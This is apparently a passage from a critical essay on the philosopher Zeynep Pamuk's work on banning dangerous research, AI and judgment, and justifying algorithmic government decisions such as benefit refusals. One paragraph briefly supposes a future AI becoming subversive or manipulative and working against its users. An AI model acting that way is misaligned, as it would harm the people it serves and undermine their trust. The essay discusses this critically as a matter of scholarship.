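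The comparison is not exact, so Pamuk modifies the framework. In a trial, the experiment itself may hurt someone, whereas many new technologies do harm only when people use them. She argues that society may still limit research to prevent those later harms, and that it may do so in response to public fear, before there is enough evidence to establish the danger.

The claim about fear is the more controversial of the two, though there are precedents for acting on it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* recalls that fear of nuclear catastrophe helped build public support for arms control, and that scientists and public health organisations pressed for the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. But the convention bans developing, producing and using such weapons and does not list research, so it does not show that fear should stop a study at the start. Fear can also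 be badly mistaken. The bioethicist Alta Charo said in Undark's *Risky Science and Public Consent* (2024) that people had asked her whether a bite from a genetically engineered mosquito would turn them into a mosquito.

Pamuk replied that misunderstanding is a reason to explain the science better, and that going ahead despite people's objections would make them trust scientists less. She also thinks that fears express values that belong in the decision. This is persuasive when people understand a danger and refuse to run the risk, but less so when a campaign has frightened them with falsehoods, as often happens with vaccines. If fear alone could justify a ban, an opponent of vaccines could use her argument to stop research that would save many lives. She needs to require that people hear the evidence first.

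Pamuk described to Undark a process in which a country could select hundreds of citizens at random, pay them for their time and let them question experts before voting. She is not keen on ballot measures because she thinks voters often do not know what the issue is. She had not previously combined her case for bans with the science court, but saw no reason not to. She wants bans to be an option because, in her view, science's past benefits do not give scientists an unlimited right to inquire.

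Charo would ask the public how much it values a benefit and how much risk it will accept, then leave the rest to technically trained regulators. This is close to the division between facts and values that Pamuk rejected in her dissertation. Charo is more convincing on technical matters such as laboratory safety standards, where errors can do serious harm. Pamuk has the better case on whether to take a planet-wide risk at all. But even her national convention would leave out most of the people at risk, since a virus that escapes in one country can kill people in another.

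### Lethal pathogens and autonomous weapons

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a dangerous pathogen, sometimes making it deadlier or easier to spread, to learn how a pandemic might start, but this work could itself start a pandemic. After experiments with the H5N1 bird flu virus, the American government's biosecurity advisers recommended that journals leave out key details of the method. Estimates of the deaths from an airborne strain as lethal as ordinary H5N1 range from 20 million to 1.6 billion.

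Figures like these show why a cost-benefit calculation may not settle much. Suppose one adviser puts the yearly chance of a pandemic from a laboratory escape at one in a thousand and uses the high estimate of deaths. The research would then cause an average of 1.6 million deaths a year. Another adviser, who assumes a chance of one in a million and uses the low estimate, would expect 20 deaths a year. The benefits are just as uncertain, since nobody knows whether the work will lead to a vaccine. Even with perfect figures, people could disagree about how much risk of catastrophe to accept for that vaccine.

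Pamuk told Undark in 2022 that the Obama administration had halted lethal pathogen research and "reversed its decision three years later", with hardly any record of the reasoning. The pause on new federal funding began in October 2014 under Obama, but it ended in December 2017 under Trump. There was also more of a record than she suggests, because biosecurity advisers published recommendations in 2016. Still, most citizens had no part in a decision that could have affected them all, which is her main complaint. She does not think scientists' sense of responsibility is enough, and wants citizens or their authorised representatives to decide.

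Limits are harder to justify for research on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Research on altered viruses is dangerous in itself because a virus can escape even if everyone involved means well, whereas a weapon kills only after somebody has chosen to build and use it. A government could in principle allow weapons research but ban the use, so Pamuk's argument depends more here on the claim that research makes later use hard to prevent. In the same interview she suggested killer robots as a possible example of research with "no conceivable benefits". Supporters of such weapons would answer that they could keep soldiers out of danger. Some of the underlying research also has peaceful uses, such as recognising objects in images, so a ban would have to separate projects that look much alike in the laboratory.

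Pamuk also argues for a ban in *Politics and Expertise*, and Cole finds it odd that she doesn't mention the military's influence over research there. The omission matters because the armed forces often pay for this work and want the result. A citizens' convention would have to overrule a defence ministry that could keep much of the evidence secret. Cole also says that Pamuk's case for public funding neglects industry. This is less true of the 2019 article, where Pamuk worries that companies and philanthropists can pursue their own idea of a good society without winning a majority. She proposes directing public money towards what they neglect. That could correct an imbalance, but it would not stop a company from doing something dangerous.

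One inference for AI, which goes beyond Pamuk's own argument, is that withdrawing public money does little to restrict systems that private firms build. An agency can halt a university project by ending its grant, but it can't do this to a company that pays for its own research. Pamuk's reasons for restricting research apply whoever pays, so a government that accepted them would need laws that bind private laboratories too. Insurers might also have some influence, as Charo expects that research they refuse to cover will not go ahead. She added that nobody seemed to have worked out yet how this would operate for the largest risks.

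## From experts to algorithms

Pamuk's articles on AI are about its use, mainly by governments, rather than restrictions on the firms that build it. Before publishing on the subject, she taught a course called Ethics of Artificial Intelligence at San Diego, where she worked from 2020 to 2022, according to her curriculum vitae. In March 2022 she began giving a talk called "Rationalizing Discrimination", and she published the article "The Promises and Perils of Predictive Politics" the same year. That November she presented "Explanation and Power: Governing with Algorithms" at Harvard, and by the following May she had also given it at Oxford, Genoa, Stanford, Groningen and the House of Commons Library.

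When the University of Oxford announced her appointment in 2023, Pamuk was working on three related projects: statistical discrimination, the automation of government services, and the effect of search engines on democracy. Statistical discrimination means treating people according to the average for their group, as when an insurer charges all young drivers more. Only the project on government services has clearly led to a publication, *Beyond transparency*, whose acknowledgements list most of the audiences that heard the talk on algorithms. Her publication lists include no article on the other two projects, although "Rationalizing Discrimination" probably came from the one on statistical discrimination.

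In the abstract for her 2023 Oxford talk, *Explanation and Power*, Pamuk proposed to explore whether an explanation could both increase a person's power to act and put that person under someone else's power. In her 2025 article, she argued that some of the most popular ways of explaining algorithms do both.

### Reckoning and judgment

Pamuk's first article on AI, *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment* (2023), was a review essay on two books, beginning with Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Smith contrasts reckoning, or powerful calculation, with judgment, which he defines as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". A system with judgment would have to distinguish the world from its own representations of it, and care about the difference. On this view, a program might find tumours on scans more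 reliably than a doctor does without understanding that there is a patient or that anything is at stake. Smith concludes that people should use systems without judgment only when they are prepared to take responsibility for every inference and piece of data involved.

Pamuk finds this account of judgment attractive and accepts that it may be a suitable standard for intelligence. But she thinks it is very demanding and notes that Smith does not defend it against rival definitions. She suspects that definitions of intelligence keep changing to emphasise whatever AI cannot yet do. People once regarded brilliant mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, then dismissed it as mindless when machines could do it. In a study from the 1920s, fourteen experts defined intelligence by abilities such as abstract thinking, problem solving and learning, all of which AI now displays.

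Her more important objection is that humans often fall short of Smith's standard too, as he admits. People's capacity for judgment is therefore a weak reason to keep a person in charge of every decision. Pamuk would compare how often people and machines get a given kind of decision wrong, and how bad the results are. She thinks society may sometimes do better without the human, even if the decision seems to need judgment.

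One of her reasons is that AI does not seem to be wilfully subversive, cruel, manipulative or self-interested, though she adds "for now". The qualification matters because a system that worked against its users could do far more harm than people would expect from its ordinary error rate. Pamuk also suggests that AI may not need to be committed to human survival if its calculations are good enough at ensuring it. But good calculations would ensure survival only if the system were using them to pursue that goal.

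Pamuk does not develop these two remarks, which are the closest the essay comes to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. She does not discuss superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) in the essay or in *Beyond transparency*.

Smith also fears that people will be so impressed by AI that they come to value calculation above judgment. Pamuk points out that critics of technocracy made a similar complaint long before machine learning, saying that technical calculation had replaced political judgment in modern government. AI may therefore be a product of this trend rather than its cause, or deeper economic and social changes may have caused both. She leaves the question open, but thinks that answering it will take political philosophy as well as theories of mind.

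This is partly why she turns to the second book, Mark Coeckelbergh's *The Political Philosophy of AI*. Coeckelbergh draws on Hannah Arendt, who thought people develop judgment by dealing with one another as citizens and imagining how things look from other points of view. Smith never says how to tell tasks that need judgment from tasks that need only reckoning, and Pamuk uses Coeckelbergh to fill that gap. She derives a rule that Coeckelbergh does not state himself, that political decisions require judgment while reckoning is enough for purely technical ones.

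This rule is hard to reconcile with her reply to Smith. Suppose a council is considering a computer program to decide which families to house first. If only errors and their consequences matter, the council should adopt the program as soon as it makes fewer mistakes than the staff. But if the decision is political, people should keep making it however well the program performs. The two positions are compatible only if they apply at different stages. Nobody can count the program's mistakes until someone has decided whether the neediest family or the one that has waited longest should come first. The council would have to make that choice by political judgment, and could then compare error rates to decide whether the staff or the program should rank the families.

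Pamuk does not make this reconciliation explicit, and it leaves her with another difficulty, because a line between political and technical decisions resembles the division between values and facts that she rejected in her dissertation. If Coeckelbergh is right that issues with AI are almost always political, her rule would leave very little to reckoning. Pamuk offers the rule only as one possible conclusion, and warns that Arendt's kind of judgment is rare among citizens and may be an elitist ideal.

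### Explaining a refusal

Pamuk's 2025 article *Beyond transparency* is about algorithmic governance, in which governments use algorithms to make or guide decisions about citizens. Pamuk cites a 2020 survey in which 45 per cent of 142 American federal agencies had experimented with machine learning. A machine-learning model can contain millions of parameters, so nobody can follow its reasoning from beginning to end. Other scholars had argued that governments must explain decisions they base on such models. Pamuk asks which explanations would let citizens challenge the government.

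In a hypothetical case, a woman who qualifies for housing benefit applies for it. The department uses machine learning to estimate the risk that a claim is ineligible, and refuses every claim that scores above 70. Her claim scores 74, so the department refuses it.

The department could give her a counterfactual explanation, which is a statement of what would have had to be different for the algorithm to decide otherwise. It might tell her that she would have scored below 70 if she had lived at one address for a year, or if her monthly income had varied less. Such an explanation is easy to understand, and the department can produce it without revealing the model or its data. Defenders also say it increases people's autonomy, because someone who knows how to reverse a bad decision can make long-term plans.

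Pamuk accepts that a correct counterfactual helps the claimant get what she wants, but writes in *Beyond transparency* that "empowering subjection is still subjection." The explanation also gives the state influence over how the woman lives. She may now stay in a damp flat or turn down extra shifts to get a favourable result from the model, without knowing why these things count against her or whether they should. Somebody also has to choose which changes to mention, and some of the best-performing methods produce only one. If the department mentions only her address, she may stay in the flat when a steadier income would have been enough.

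The stakes are higher in child protection, where parents who want to keep a child would have little choice but to follow instructions to move house or enter treatment. Human officials make demands like these too, but Pamuk thinks automation makes them worse because parents lose the chance to argue their case with a person, and the advice may make no sense to them. She adds that people who comply make the model more accurate, which makes it harder to reform. That last point is doubtful, because an ineligible claimant could also stay at one address for a year, and the score would then become a worse guide to who qualifies.

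A second approach is transparency, which means disclosing an algorithm's code, data, design or other information about how it works. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires many such disclosures. When a model is too complex to read, experts often build a simpler one that imitates it and use that to estimate how much each factor contributed to a result. The department might then give the woman a chart showing that her uneven income added 15 points to her score and her changes of address added nine.

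She would know what had counted against her, but not whether 15 points was reasonable. The simpler model may also misrepresent the original, and only someone who understands its limits can tell. Pamuk says that transparency gives people both too much information and too little, because they cannot interpret the technical detail they receive. They and many officials come to depend on experts, who often work for the company that built the system. These experts can choose what to emphasise and what to call bias, and citizens have no established way to hold them to account. Pamuk had a similar worry about advisory committees, but here the advisers may also be selling the product. She still considers transparency better than secrecy, provided that other institutions keep the experts in check.

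Pamuk has good evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that openness is not enough. Staff there use a machine-learning score to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The county published much of its data and methodology, commissioned outside evaluations and let a researcher observe the screening centre. Academics then disagreed about the results. The designers reported that the tool had reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant bias. Another team found racial disparities in its predictions, which shrank only because staff distrusted the scores. Specialists could debate the tool, but in Pamuk's view county officials never defended their aims and trade-offs in a forum that the families most affected could reach.

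### Justifying the whole system

Pamuk instead proposes a system-level justification, in which officials defend the whole system of data, model, decision rule and staff by appealing to political values. They would explain why they set it up, what they designed it to achieve, how well it does so, and who gains or loses. They might never be able to say why changes of address predict ineligible claims. The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that administrative law does not require such an intuitive link. Pamuk thinks they may be right about the law, but that democratic accountability requires more. Citizens can still judge a system's purpose and effects when nobody can explain its individual predictions.

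In the benefits case, the minister might tell Parliament that the policy aimed to reduce wrongful payments. Suppose that 4,000 of 100,000 claims are ineligible. With a threshold of 70, the department refuses 10,000 claims, 7,000 of them from people who qualify. With a threshold of 85, it would refuse 3,000, half of them from people who qualify. By choosing the lower threshold, the minister has stopped another 1,500 ineligible claims and turned away another 5,500 eligible people. If most of them work irregular hours, the policy also harms people in insecure jobs most. The woman can now see that her refusal was part of a political choice, find others in the same position and argue that the choice was wrong.

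The officials who buy and use a system must give this justification to the public, and may also have to call on the designers to defend particular choices. Pamuk does not expect everyone to accept the reasons, which may be openly partisan, but they should refer to values that citizens recognise, such as fairness or freedom. Citizens can then question officials through legislatures, public hearings, the press or protest, and can also blame experts whose choices caused harm. She wants these channels to supplement legal challenges.

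Her main example of success is the algorithm that the British government used to assign A-level grades in 2020, after the pandemic forced it to cancel the exams. Almost 40 per cent of students received lower grades than they expected, and strong students at large state schools had the biggest reductions. The government explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep each year's results similar. According to Pamuk, these explanations let the public connect particular design choices to the unfair results. Protests followed, and both the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education lost their jobs.

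As she points out, this algorithm did not use machine learning. Unlike a benefits claimant, the students could also compare their grades with what they and their teachers had expected, so many would have known something was wrong without any explanation from the government. The case is good evidence that people will punish officials for a visibly unfair system, but weaker evidence that a justification would reveal unfairness nobody had noticed.

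Pamuk's example from the Trump administration is closer to that second situation. In March 2025 the State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", under which it would use AI to find foreign students whose social media accounts appeared to support terrorist groups, and revoke their visas. News outlets reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. A counterfactual explanation would show other students which phrases to avoid, greatly harming free speech, and experts would have to interpret a list of heavily weighted phrases. Pamuk would instead make officials answer questions that people with no technical training can argue about: how they defined terms such as "pro-Hamas", whose posts they used to train the system, and how many mistaken revocations they would accept to avoid missing one sympathiser.

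### Lazar and the duty to explain

The philosopher Seth Lazar also thinks that governments owe explanations to the whole political community, not only to the person a decision affects. Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that AI lets fewer people have a larger effect on more lives. He holds that such power must normally meet three conditions: it serves a justified goal, those who hold it follow proper procedures, and the community has authorised them to use it. Reasonably competent citizens must also be able to find out whether those in power are following the procedures and have the community's authorisation. They cannot do this with an opaque system unless those in power explain it.

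In her response to the published version of the paper, Pamuk calls this approach "forensic" because it assesses officials against existing standards. She prefers one that lets citizens, whom officials serve, decide which standards to apply, because machine learning does more than carry out existing policy. It can sort people into new groups and redistribute advantages among them, much as a new budget rule would. She thinks the A-level algorithm would have passed Lazar's tests, since the education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate by any legally protected characteristic. People still rejected it because it favoured private schools.

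The contrast with Lazar is less sharp than Pamuk suggests. Lazar includes contestability and accountability among his procedural conditions, and says citizens must ultimately be able to replace leaders who do not meet their expectations. He also treats a justified goal as a separate requirement, so an algorithm could pass the procedural tests Pamuk lists and still be wrong on his account. Pamuk does add a point about what officials must disclose, since citizens who learn only that the department followed its rules cannot tell how many eligible people those rules exclude. But Lazar's theory is broader, because it covers the power of private companies as well as governments.

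### Limits of the proposal

A system-level justification does little for the woman who needs her housing benefit this month. Even if the minister admits that the threshold is too low, the woman still has to show that her own claim is valid. To do that, she needs the evidence against her and someone who can correct the decision. A counterfactual might also help her find the mistake. Pamuk's proposal is best understood as an addition to individual explanations and appeals. Her argument about dependence doesn't justify withholding counterfactuals, though it is a good reason not to rely on them alone.

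Experts also remain more important than her contrast with transparency implies. Someone has to produce the minister's figures on wrongful refusals, and the Allegheny case shows that specialists can disagree about whether a system is biased even when they have the data. Citizens may understand a claim that the system treats poor families fairly and still be unable to check it. Pamuk's proposal makes the political choices easier to see, but citizens would still need independent experts to test the factual claims.

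Officials may also have little to fear from the people they harm. The foreign students in the visa case cannot vote, and a government might gain support by defending the policy in the partisan terms that Pamuk allows. American citizens could object on the students' behalf, but enough of them would have to care. Pamuk acknowledges that justification works only with an engaged public, effective ways to punish officials and a political culture in which officials are usually held accountable. Where these are missing, courts that protect individual rights matter more than a better explanation.

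Finally, officials would give these justifications only after the system had made its decisions. Pamuk says that fully democratic control would also include public participation at the design stage, but she does not work out how. Aytac, a political theorist at Utrecht University, goes further and proposes giving boards of randomly selected citizens the authority to govern the algorithms of large technology platforms. A board like this in the benefits department could have rejected the threshold of 70 before anyone lost money. But it would also hold binding power without being elected, which is the reason Pamuk gave for keeping her science court's verdicts advisory.
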